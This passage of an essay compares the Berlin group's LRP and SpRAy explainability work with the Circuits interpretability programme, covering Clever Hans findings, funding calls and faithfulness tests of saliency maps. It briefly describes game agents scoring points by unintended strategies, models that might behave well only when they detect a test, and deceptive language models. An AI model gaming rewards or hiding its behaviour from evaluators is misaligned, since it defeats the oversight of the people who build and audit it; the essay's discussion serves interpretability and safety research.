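SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image with LRP and shrinks them all to the same small size, 20 by 20 in this case. It then links each heatmap to those most similar to it. Let W be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the number of links that each heatmap has. The method examines the eigenvalues of

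L = D − W.

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if the first of four heatmaps is linked only to the second, and the third only to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually share a few links, which makes the smallest eigenvalues slightly larger than zero, so the researchers looked for a sudden jump in the values. They used a normalised version of L to compare classes of different sizes.

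The analysis revealed four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used on horse pictures. One group of heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same square puts it in different places. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance falls, so a person still has to work out what each group has in common and whether it is a legitimate reason to predict "horse".

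This result depended on the heatmaps. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs, they found one main group, with pictures arranged by colour and composition. The deep network's heatmaps for horses also formed one main group, as one would expect if the network based its predictions on the horses.

SpRAy revealed a new flaw in the deep network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the empty strips at the edges with copies of the outermost pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. To check the finding, they filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while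 plain sky blue raised it for pictures with no aeroplane. The flaw was limited, since the network did not depend mainly on the strips.

Planting a flaw gives researchers a cleaner test of SpRAy, because they know the right answer in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) coloured half the images of the digit 0 red and left all the other images white. SpRAy separated the heatmaps into two groups, one where the model classified by colour and one where it classified by shape. Earlier, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had extended the method to larger datasets and to repairing models.

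The source tag and the blue strips both meet Olah's definition of an unknown problem, because nobody had thought to test for them and good scores hid them. Lapuschkin and colleagues published this work two years before he drew the distinction and a year before *Zoom In*. They also connected it to safety, comparing the horse classifier to a game-playing agent that circled a lagoon to collect points. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, had described that agent in 2016. Lapuschkin and colleagues called such failures "concrete problems on AI safety" and cited a paper by Jan Leike, whom Elhage and colleagues would thank in their 2021 paper. The Berlin group knew of at least some safety research before the Circuits thread began, and believed that its own methods could contribute.

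### What remained different

LRP could explain both the Fisher vector classifier and the deep network because it requires only that a prediction can be broken into successive steps. The Circuits researchers studied neural networks specifically, and much of what they wanted to understand, such as how neurons combine simple features into complex ones, has no counterpart in the Fisher vector classifier. Olah was also looking ahead to large language models. Highlighting pixels in an image can expose an obvious error, such as relying on a copyright notice to recognize a horse, but highlighting words in a long text may not show whether the model reasoned well.

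The two communities differed more in the models they studied than in the failures they looked for. The source tag and the blue strips were accidental features of the data, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied networks trained to play Atari games. In a pinball game, one network steered the ball by nudging the table. It sent the ball through one target exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then kept it bouncing through another to collect points. Heatmaps from a single game showed that it ignored the flippers entirely. The researchers asked whether this was cheating and warned that unintended strategies could be dangerous in applications such as medicine. Safety researchers have much the same worry about systems that earn reward in ways their designers did not intend.

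Deception is the clearest remaining difference. The horse classifier misled people, but it had no representation of the people examining it and could not have changed its behaviour in response to them. Olah wanted to know whether a language model internally represents a statement as false and asserts it anyway. Relevance scores alone cannot answer that, because they might show which words or hidden units contributed to the statement but not what those units represent. SpRAy can reveal a strategy only if the model uses it on the images under study, so a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test might produce no suspicious group of heatmaps.

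The concern about deception separates the two communities' long-term aims more than their work around 2020. The Circuits researchers were then studying an image classifier, where deception was no more a risk than in the horse classifier. Their interest in deception can explain why they wanted to read the network's weights, but it gave them no reason to avoid LRP on the models they were studying.

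## Who paid for the research

Some donors to AI safety research share Olah's worry about deceptive models, while the Berlin group receives German public money. Each side may have kept to the questions its own funders cared about. But funding could have caused the separation only if it came first and made each side's methods harder or less rewarding for the other to use.

### Public money in Berlin

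BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, grew out of two research centres at TU Berlin. According to BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research “Made In Berlin”*, the federal government began funding the big data centre in 2014 and the machine learning centre in 2018. In January 2020, two months before *Zoom In*, the federal research ministry and the State of Berlin announced they would merge the two. Bernstein Network's *Novel cutting-edge AI research Centre in Berlin is funded* (2020) put the federal contribution at more than €32 million for 2019 to 2022. The State of Berlin added eight professorships and had already set aside €3.5 million for them.

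Since July 2022 BIFOLD has had a permanent budget of €22 million a year, half from the federal government and half from the State of Berlin. Most of that has little to do with LRP. BIFOLD's 14 research groups and more than 150 employees work on databases, satellite data and computer security as well as machine learning. Explainable AI is one of its themes, and one group works on explainable machine learning in medicine.

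When the permanent funding began, Müller, a co-director of BIFOLD and co-author of the LRP paper, said that what mattered was using AI to gain new insights in areas such as medicine and chemistry. Explanations of single predictions suit that goal, but Müller was already pursuing it before the institute existed. He co-wrote a 2009 drug-discovery paper with Baehrens and colleagues, five years before federal money reached the first of the two centres. These grants therefore helped an existing interest continue, though earlier grants may have encouraged it.

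BIFOLD's published aims were also broad: research on big data and machine learning, technology for science and business, and the training of experts. A Berlin researcher could have justified trying activation patching under the first aim.

### The 2021 call and its six conditions

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, invited researchers to apply for grants. The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving, according to the grants directory Granted AI. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project for up to two years. Anyone could apply, whether they worked at a university, in a company or alone, so researchers in Germany were eligible.

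Interpretability was one of four research directions in the call, and Olah wrote the text for it. He set six conditions for projects. Here is how LRP would have fared if an applicant had offered nothing else:

| Olah's condition | LRP on its own |
|---|---|
| Map the network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand | Fails, because it returns scores for one input |
| Prefer a rigorous account of a small part to a looser account of the whole | Debatable |
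| Be able to discover unexpected algorithms, without assuming in advance what the network computes | Partly meets it |
| Work on standard, widely used networks | Meets it |
| Have a plausible path to full mechanistic understanding | Fails |
| Plausibly scale to complete understanding, given enough human effort | Cheap to run on large networks, but more scores do not add up to complete understanding |

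LRP meets the fourth condition most clearly. Bach and colleagues produced heatmaps for a ready-made image network without retraining it, and needed only a modest processor. LRP meets the third condition less clearly. Together with SpRAy, it exposed blue strips in the aeroplane pictures that nobody had suspected, but a person still had to work out the strategy behind the heatmaps.

The second condition is harder to judge. A single prediction is certainly a small target, but Bach and colleagues left users to choose among propagation rules and warned that some relevance might reach a dead end in the lower layers and be distributed at random. A strict reviewer could have questioned whether such an account was rigorous.

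A proposal that offered only heatmaps would probably have been rejected for failing the first condition alone. In the toy network from the first section, LRP gives the hidden units relevances of 6 and 1. These scores don't "map neural network parameters to human understandable algorithms", which Olah required. But an applicant could have used them to decide which unit to study first, then read from h1's weights that it adds the two inputs. The second step is what Olah wanted, and LRP would have saved some searching.

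Olah expected most successful projects to resemble the Circuits thread, but he was open to other ideas that met his conditions. He also wanted ways to find the few parts of a large model that matter for a safety question, so that auditors would not have to read all of it. His hypothetical example of a great success was finding a group of neurons responsible for social reasoning that made up only 0.1 per cent of the model. Ranking hidden units by relevance is an obvious first way to narrow the search, although a high score would not by itself show that a unit was involved in social reasoning.

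Open Philanthropy's call did not cover projects solely about LRP, but applicants could use LRP as a tool. The application form may have discouraged more people than the technical conditions did. Applicants had to explain how their results would help avoid certain failures in training advanced AI, or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking systems would take most of humanity's influence over the future. Open Philanthropy promised to examine these answers critically. It also thought researchers who understood its views about AI risk would do more fruitful work.

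The Berlin group could have written such an answer. Open Philanthropy's list of failures included a system that stays capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong objective, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had already warned about unintended strategies. Still, a scientist who had spent years on tissue images might have found it odd to justify the next grant by citing the risk of human disempowerment.

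Some researchers may never have seen the call. Open Philanthropy published it on its website, and two of its staff, Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, posted the sections on the Alignment Forum. The foundation later published a list of successful proposals, which can show whether a Berlin group won a grant, but not whether one applied and was rejected or never considered applying.

Financial need may also have mattered. On 17 December 2021, a month before Open Philanthropy's deadline, a committee of the German federal and state governments settled the permanent funding of BIFOLD and four other German AI centres. A million dollars over two years would have been useful to any research group, but the Berlin researchers now had secure funding for their institute, so they had less reason than most to learn to describe their work in a new funder's terms.

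### Later calls

Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent research on interpretability. The research was supposed to improve people's understanding of neural networks, and the grant notice names no method, so he would have been free to use LRP. The grant also can't explain why he overlooked LRP when he developed attribution patching, because he ran those experiments as an employee of Anthropic.

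By 2025 Open Philanthropy was spending on a larger scale. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it planned to give out roughly $40 million over five months, in grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Seven of the 21 research areas it listed were on the transparency of models. In nominal terms, the call was worth nearly twice BIFOLD's annual budget, though neither sum was for interpretability alone.

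The funding terms for interpretability had also loosened. Olah had required a path to full mechanistic understanding, but the foundation would now fund anything from "useful kludges" to new ways of making models transparent. It especially wanted practical uses of a model's internals, such as finding inputs that make the model misbehave, because researchers had found few cases where interpretability outperformed methods that ignore the internals. It also wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most popular way to find features. An LRP project that improved on existing tools for one of these tasks would have had a reasonable case for funding.

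Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". This is a sensible way to run a call for proposals, since evaluators judge best what they know, but it can leave work they haven't read without funding. If the evaluators know the circuits literature and not the Berlin papers, they will describe research areas in the language of circuits, and applicants will write proposals to match. Funding would then prolong a separation that began elsewhere, even if nobody had rejected LRP.

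Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropic funder, opened a call for interpretability research in 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, and accepted applications from anywhere. It capped indirect costs at 10 per cent, which might be a drawback for universities that normally charge more.

The subject was much narrower than the eligibility rules. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer the models away from it, and that outperform methods without access to the model's weights. It excluded interpretability methods with no clear application to deception. This ruled out several established uses of explainable AI, including scientific discovery, as well as some mainstream mechanistic work. For example, a better training objective for sparse autoencoders would have been out of scope without a test of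 whether it helped to monitor or steer models. A proposal based on LRP could have been in or out of scope, depending on its application.

Researchers whose work didn't fit one Schmidt Sciences programme could seek funding from another, which was offering up to $5 million per project for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI.

The interpretability call also reached people who don't read safety forums. Tel Aviv University listed it for its engineering, exact sciences, humanities and social sciences faculties (*Request for Proposals*, 2026), and UC Santa Cruz advertised it to science faculty (*Open call*, 2026). By 2026, an academic could learn about funding for this research from a university grants office, but the two fields had separated long before then.

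### Which came first

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call came nineteen months after *Zoom In*, and Anthropic's first language-model paper came out before the call closed. Open Philanthropy expected to make final decisions in late March 2022, so no project could have used this money until the circuits programme was two years old and its founders had chosen their methods.

These dates rule out Open Philanthropy's call for proposals as an influence on the early work, but they don't rule out philanthropy in general. OpenAI and Anthropic paid the people who did that work. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that relied on donations, and investors financed Anthropic. Some of those donors and investors may have cared about the same risks as Open Philanthropy, and their money could have reached interpretability researchers as salaries. An employer can also shape research without a call for proposals, by deciding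 whom to hire and what to praise.

Olah's description of the interpretability work that Open Philanthropy should support suggests that the research shaped the grant conditions more than the reverse. The foundation asked him for it after he had led the Circuits thread, and he used the thread as his main evidence that neural networks could be reverse-engineered. The foundation was funding a programme that already had results, a method and a leader.

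A blog post from November 2021, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, supports this order of events. Its writer, who feared that powerful AI might do something deliberately destructive, had become much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years and gave Olah much of the credit. The writer was most impressed by an experiment on curve detectors. Switching these neurons off reduced an image network's accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and replacing them with a version the researchers wrote by hand recovered about half of the loss. The writer thought the experiment was preliminary and the sample small, but was persuaded that this was the right kind of work. The post shows that early circuits research could win over people in the safety community before any work had been funded through the call, though one enthusiast's view doesn't show what the foundation's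 staff were thinking.

After 2021, the funding could also have widened the gap less directly, by shaping what newcomers learned. Olah recommended studying new features and circuits as a starter project because the risk of failure was fairly low. He pointed applicants to notebooks that reproduced results from the Circuits thread. He also warned that interpretability research can drift away from what a model does, and suggested describing other work in terms of circuits as a check. The November post recommended that newcomers finish the work on curve detectors.

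This was practical advice, and a beginner with a year of funding would have been wise to take it, but doing so meant spending that year on feature visualisation and circuits instead of relevance rules. Later posts that link to Olah's text include a beginner's guide to mechanistic interpretability in transformers and an advertisement for a research programme in Berkeley, both from 2022. People could therefore come across the grant conditions and read them without applying for a grant.

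Grant records can't show how much of this separation was due to money. A student who gets a grant to study circuits and then publishes on circuits may have been drawn to the subject by the grant, or may have sought the grant because of an existing interest. The published records look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them would require comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with applicants who narrowly lost, to see whether the two groups went on to use different methods. Grant records also leave out proposals that nobody wrote because the conditions seemed discouraging, and restrictions on subject would have most of their effect by preventing such proposals.

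### Two papers with mixed funding

Two recent papers from the Berlin group provide a small test. The first, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, is the 2025 paper that combines LRP with patching. The second, by Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extends LRP so that researchers can compute the relevance of any set of neurons and compare it across layers. Their acknowledgements list these sources of support:

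| Source | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2025 | Xiong and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German federal research ministry, for BIFOLD | Yes | Yes |
| Korean government | Not listed | Two grants to Müller |
| Academies and fellowships | Not listed | Hector Fellow Academy (Müller); a Schmidt Sciences fellowship (Schnake) |
| AI safety training programme | MATS 8.0 (Rezaei Jafari) | Not listed |

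Rezaei Jafari had partial support from MATS, a programme that trains people for research on AI safety, and completed the foundational experiments for the 2025 paper there. LRP was central to the project, which is evidence that safety money did not discourage use of the method. German public money did not prevent the work either, since the same acknowledgement lists the ministry's support for BIFOLD.

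The result counts against a strict version of the funding explanation, in which each funder's money keeps researchers on one side. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, because Rezaei Jafari belonged to the Berlin group and could easily have learned LRP there. A tougher test would be a team with safety funding and no link to Berlin. The result also can't separate the effect of funding from that of working with particular colleagues. Nanda co-wrote the paper, and a training programme offers colleagues and advice as well as financial support, so contact between the two sides may have mattered more than the funding.

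Xiong and colleagues acknowledge no funding from a safety programme, yet they cite the 2021 Anthropic paper by Elhage and colleagues, a 2023 paper on finding circuits automatically and a review of mechanistic interpretability for language models. Evidently, researchers without safety funding could take notice of the circuits programme by 2026. Schnake's fellowship came through a programme for AI in science at the University of Toronto. The philanthropic organisation that funded it was also offering money for research on deceptive models, so it was supporting people on both sides, for different purposes.

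However, the two papers are not independent evidence. The five people who wrote the 2026 paper had all worked with Rezaei Jafari on a 2025 paper about explanations that use logical relationships between features. They could have learned about circuits from a colleague without any change in their funding.

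## Tests of faithfulness and how they were received

Researchers would have had good reason to avoid LRP if its explanations were wrong. From 2015 on, several groups tested whether heatmaps were faithful. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained classifier relies on, so each test has to measure a proxy for faithfulness. The tests disagree about LRP partly because they use different proxies.

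### Overwriting the pixels that matter most

If a heatmap is right, destroying the regions it scores highest should quickly lower the classifier's score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a test. They divided each image into squares of nine by nine pixels and overwrote the squares with random values, starting with the one the heatmap scored highest. After 100 squares they had replaced 15.7 per cent of the image. Their measure is the average drop in the score f, where x_k is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements:

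AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x_0) − f(x_k)], summed from k = 0 to L and averaged over all images.

Suppose two replacements take a score from 10 to 6 and then to 3. The drops from the original score are 0, 4 and 7, so the measure is their average, 11/3, or about 3.7. A heatmap that ranked the same two squares in the opposite order might take the score from 10 to 9 and then to 3, and the measure would be 8/3, or about 2.7. The better ranking gets the higher value because the score falls earlier.

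Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and two ready-made classifiers, and repeated the random replacement ten times. They tested three versions of LRP. Two used the basic rule with a stabilising term of 0.01 or 100 in the denominator, and the third weighted positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1. They compared these with the size of the gradient at each pixel, an older method called deconvolution that runs a network's filters backwards, and a random order. LRP did best on all three collections, with the stabilised rules slightly better than the third version. On one collection, gradient heatmaps did worse than the random order.

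LRP's heatmaps were also the tidiest. In one of two file formats, they averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes, compared with 22 to 25 for gradient heatmaps. The researchers counted this in LRP's favour, since a good heatmap should highlight only the relevant regions. But later tests showed that a tidy heatmap can have little to do with the network.

LRP's own developers ran this comparison, although they used other people's classifiers unchanged and did not tune LRP's settings. A more serious limitation is that random squares produce images unlike any in the training data, and this unfamiliarity may itself lower the score. The comparison also left out gradient times input, the method most closely related to LRP's simplest rule.

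The basic rule and activation times gradient gave the same numbers in the toy network, and they match in any ReLU network without biases. At the output, relevance equals activation times gradient because the gradient of the output with respect to itself is 1. One layer down, the basic rule multiplies that relevance by x_i · w_ij / z_j. An active ReLU unit's activation is z_j, so z_j cancels and leaves x_i times its gradient. The same cancellation happens at each layer down to the input.

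Criticism of gradient times input therefore also applies to the simplest LRP rule, but not automatically to rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. The equivalence also makes the 2015 result harder to interpret, because some of LRP's advantage over plain gradients may have come from multiplying by the input.

### A linear model that subtracts noise

Two years later, Müller co-wrote *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017), which argued that LRP gave the wrong explanation even for a linear model. Its example has two inputs. The first is the number y that the model has to predict, plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best model subtracts the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1.

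The basic LRP rule, which they call the z-rule, gives each input its value times its weight. Here are two cases with the same y:

| y | Noise | Inputs | Relevance under the basic rule | Contribution of the signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | (0.5, 0) |
| 0.5 | −1 | (−0.5, −1) | (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |

The relevances add up to 0.5 in both cases, as conservation requires, but they mostly reflect the noise. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the last column is correct, because only the first input contains information about y. They blamed this effect for the noisy look of heatmaps made with the basic rule.

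LRP's result is defensible as a description of what the model does. The model does subtract 2 in the first case, and an explanation of its computation should include that subtraction. The last column describes where the information lies in the data, which one cannot learn from the model's weights alone. Reading the weights, as the Circuits researchers later did, therefore also fails by this standard.

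Kindermans and colleagues criticized relevance methods but expected them to improve, and they proposed a repair called PatternAttribution, which learns from data which part of each unit's input carries the signal. They tested it on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, with a removal test much like the earlier one. PatternAttribution did best by a large margin. The basic LRP rule came second, slightly ahead of an estimate based on the weights and well ahead of a random order.

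The paper also shows that Olah was close to this debate. Its authors thank him for "valuable discussions" in the same sentence as Grégoire Montavon, one of LRP's inventors. The PatternLRP paper that *Zoom In* cites appears to be an earlier version of the same work. So Olah very probably knew what LRP was three years before the Circuits thread and had heard about its problems from people who worked on it.

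### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that explains a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the network's weights with random values, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output to the input. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. They used Inception v3, a later relative of the classifier studied in the Circuits thread, as well as smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

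Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which marks the image regions that most affect a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the classifier.

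Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but they did test gradient times input, which they noted is equivalent to one form of LRP. After scrambling, the heatmap still looked like the original, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But the signs became random, so the correlation with the original signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

Multiplying by the input explains both findings. A black pixel has the value zero, so it scores zero whatever the weights are. A bright pixel usually gets a large score, and random weights make that score positive or negative by chance. Someone who looked only at the outline of the digit would therefore miss the change in which pixels counted for and against the prediction.

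Integrated gradients, the saliency method that mechanistic researchers later adopted, behaved in nearly the same way, so this evidence gave no reason to use it while rejecting the simplest LRP rule. Adebayo and colleagues did not claim to settle the matter for any method, and hoped for better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### The same heatmap for a cat and a dog

The most damaging test of LRP came from Freie Universität Berlin, in the same city as the group that invented LRP. In *When Explanations Lie*, released three months before *Zoom In*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including five versions of LRP.

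Their main target was a version of LRP that passes relevance only along positive contributions. For example, a network might have two units in every layer, with each unit passing 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40 per cent to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit. The split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. An explanation of "dog" starts with all the relevance on the second unit, and after three layers the split is 49.6 to 50.4. After ten layers the two explanations differ by about one part in ten million.

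Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens quite generally. A rule with only positive contributions multiplies matrices that have no negative entries, and under mild conditions their product approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers, which distinguish cats from dogs, can then change the heatmap's scale but not its pattern.

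The proof does not cover rules that allow negative contributions, so they measured the effect on 200 images. They put random relevance values at a high layer, propagated them down, and checked whether different starting values ended up pointing in the same direction:

| Version of LRP | How it treats contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Positive and negative together | Did not converge |
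| α = 1, β = 0 | Positive only | Converged, among the fastest |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Positive counted twice, negative subtracted once | Converged |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Both weighted heavily | Converged considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Composite | Basic rule in the final dense layers, one of the first two weighted rules in the convolutional layers | Coarse changes possible on VGG-16; converged on ResNet-50 |

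On a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". PatternAttribution, the repair from 2017, had the same problem. The basic rule avoided it because that rule is equivalent to gradient times input. DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative relevance mix, also avoided it.

The version of LRP in which these tests found no fault was one that users could compute with ordinary gradients. The versions that set LRP apart by producing cleaner heatmaps had proven or measured faults. A well-informed sceptic in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that LRP had little to add.

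Sixt and colleagues also suggested why so few people had noticed the fault. Standard test images usually show one kind of object, so a heatmap that ignores the class still highlights the right object. When a heatmap looks odd, it is easy to blame the network. Some applications may also be little affected, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are informative and the image contains little evidence against the disease. The criticism also doesn't undermine the finding that the horse classifier relied on a source tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had confirmed it by pasting the tag onto another picture.

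### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that included most of LRP's inventors, responded to the scrambling test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first compared methods on three image networks and 1,000 images by replacing the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than those gradient methods when the researchers scrambled the networks' weights.

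Part of the trouble lay in how the test compared heatmaps. It used a measure of structural similarity that includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two identical heatmaps give 1. Two heatmaps of pure random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that produced noise and ignored the network would therefore do very well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may have flattered them.

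Binder and colleagues also argued that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot use it, so a faithful heatmap should not highlight the grass before or after the scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of a second group of the same size. If the first group's contribution is positive, the second group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time under random weights. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising one layer barely changed the scores for the 1,000 classes, so a faithful heatmap should hardly have changed either.

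They still thought the test could show whether scrambling affects a heatmap at all, but not that it could rank the methods that pass. They also admitted that blurring parts of an image is an imperfect test.

This reply is convincing about the scrambling test but much less so about the cat and the dog, because Sixt and colleagues had compared explanations of different classes in a network whose weights had not been scrambled. Both sets of results can be true. If a picture contains one object, a heatmap that outlines it will do well when researchers blur the highlighted regions, even if the heatmap would have been the same for any other class.

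Others also doubted the scrambling test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) compared networks trained on different tasks, using images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test, so its earlier failure depended partly on the data. Sixt and colleagues had also confirmed a bug in the original code that kept some guided backpropagation heatmaps identical when the early layers changed.

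Researchers were still trying to explain these results in 2025. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that modified backpropagation shows which input information the network used, and that people misread the result as a score for each pixel. It also acknowledges that such methods have found spurious correlations.

### How the criticism reached safety researchers

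In the safety community, the scrambling test had become a standard argument against saliency methods by 2023. That year a researcher who had co-written *Toward Transparent AI*, the survey of interpretability research, published a series of posts about the field for safety researchers. The post on saliency reproduced heatmaps from Adebayo and colleagues and concluded that some of these methods did not seem clearly better than an edge detector. It did not discuss the reply by Binder and colleagues, which had come out a few months earlier.

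The post also reported a new benchmark. The researchers trained a network to respond to planted triggers, small patterns that changed its prediction, so they knew which pixels ought to matter. They ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a free software library, and measured the average distance between each heatmap and a map of the trigger. Most methods usually scored better than an edge detector, but all except one, a simple method from 2013, nearly always scored worse than a blank image.

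A heatmap can have a higher error than a blank image and still be informative. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a trigger covers four of them. A blank heatmap is wrong by 1 on each of the four trigger pixels, for an average error of 0.04. A heatmap that scores the trigger at 1 and everything else at 0.1 has an average error of 0.096, more than twice as much, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. The post's author conceded this point but added that the blank image was still easy to beat, because a heatmap that highlighted one correct pixel and nothing else would have a lower error.

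The post does not mention LRP in its account of the results. Captum implements both LRP and gradient times input, so either may have been among the 16. Even if LRP was, a poor result would apply only to one version with one set of options, and Sixt and colleagues had shown how much the version matters.

The author's main objection, which did not depend on benchmarks, was that saliency methods can only show which features of existing inputs a network uses, and that an engineer could learn the same by looking at how the network handles a test set. He knew of one case in which anyone had learned something new about a model from these methods. In that case, scores for individual words had helped people write inputs that fooled a language classifier, though this took a great deal of human effort.

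The Berlin work on horses and aeroplanes, then four years old, looks like a second case. Looking at the test images had not been enough to reveal the source tags. The author may have known the study and judged it differently, but he invited readers to send further examples, which suggests that he was short of evidence and open to more. The same series also criticised mechanistic research for picking favourable results and working on toy problems, so he was not defending circuits against a rival.

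### What the tests justified

The evidence supports the claim that some saliency methods fail to explain the network they are applied to. Guided backpropagation and the positive-only LRP rule are the clearest examples, because their heatmaps can ignore the layers that make the final decision. Anyone auditing a dangerous model would have been right to distrust these two methods.

The test results do not show that all relevance methods are useless. Plain gradients passed the scrambling test, the basic LRP rule did not have the convergence problem, and Sixt and colleagues pointed to negative relevance as a way to fix the other methods. The four tests also evaluated heatmaps of pixels and did not examine the accuracy of scores for hidden units near the output. Those scores should be less affected than pixel scores, because relevance becomes less specific as it passes down through the layers.

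The dispute explains a fair part of the early distance between the two fields. The criticism peaked between 2018 and early 2020, and much of it came from Google Brain. Olah has described the scepticism about saliency there, and he had talked to some of the critics, so it was sensible for him to start a programme that did not depend on heatmaps. The criticism doesn't explain why nobody in that programme tried the versions of LRP that had passed the tests, or tried LRP on hidden units.

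The dispute explains much less of the separation after 2022. The safety community had moved to language models, and none of these tests used a transformer. Researchers also had a better way to check an attribution method, which was to patch a component and see whether the predicted effect occurred. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that LRP-based estimates matched activation patching more closely than attribution patching did. Attribution patching also had known errors, but mechanistic researchers studied and corrected them. If they had treated LRP the same way, they could have run the 2025 comparison soon after the first LRP rules for transformers appeared in 2022.

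## What researchers say about the split

Mechanistic researchers did not try LRP on language models for three years. Test results cannot show why, so their motives have to be judged from what people have said, and several have been fairly frank. Olah has explained where the word "mechanistic" came from, and his explanation is directly relevant to methods like LRP.

### Why Olah wanted a new word

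In 2024 Olah wrote two Twitter posts about the term "mechanistic interpretability", which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint in shortened form. In one, he recalled introducing the term to separate his work on circuits from much of what others were doing around 2018, "notably saliency maps". Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of such maps. In the other, he described a walk shortly before he left Google Brain, when a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit", because saliency maps had put them off the whole subject. Olah wanted such sceptics to realise that he was talking about something different and to give it a second look.

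This is direct evidence that he meant to keep his distance from the family of methods that includes LRP. The dates are also consistent with this, since he places the decision around 2018 and the Circuits thread began in 2020. He doesn't mention LRP in either of the reprinted passages, though he very probably knew it was one of these methods.

Olah was reporting his colleagues' opinion of saliency maps, though, and said less about his own. He chose the word partly for its effect on an audience. A researcher who needs sceptics to reconsider has a reason to keep heatmaps out of his papers even if he thinks some of them are sound. That might be why nobody on the Circuits team seems to have asked which versions of LRP had passed the tests. A good result for one version would have done little to persuade people who had already dismissed saliency maps.

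He also gave a reason unrelated to sceptics. At OpenAI he used the word for his team's goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms, and he could have had that goal even if every saliency map had been perfectly faithful. The posts therefore support two of the explanations for the gap, different aims and the dispute over faithfulness, but don't show how much each one counted. He was also recalling events from about six years earlier, and by then he knew how well the word had caught on.

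Olah told the story of the blunt colleague to a live audience in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* and offered to talk to any sceptics afterwards. He gave no reason there for the colleague's remark, so the link to saliency maps comes only from the 2024 post.

In the talk, Olah also took questions about the pictures he uses to show what a neuron responds to. He compared them to variable names in a computer program, which are suggestive labels that come with a little evidence. The weights are the program itself, and a patient researcher can trace them back layer by layer to the input. Someone who relies on a heatmap usually has no comparable way to check it without running a further experiment, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the source tag onto a sports car. Olah could therefore accept the case against saliency maps without worrying much about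 his own pictures.

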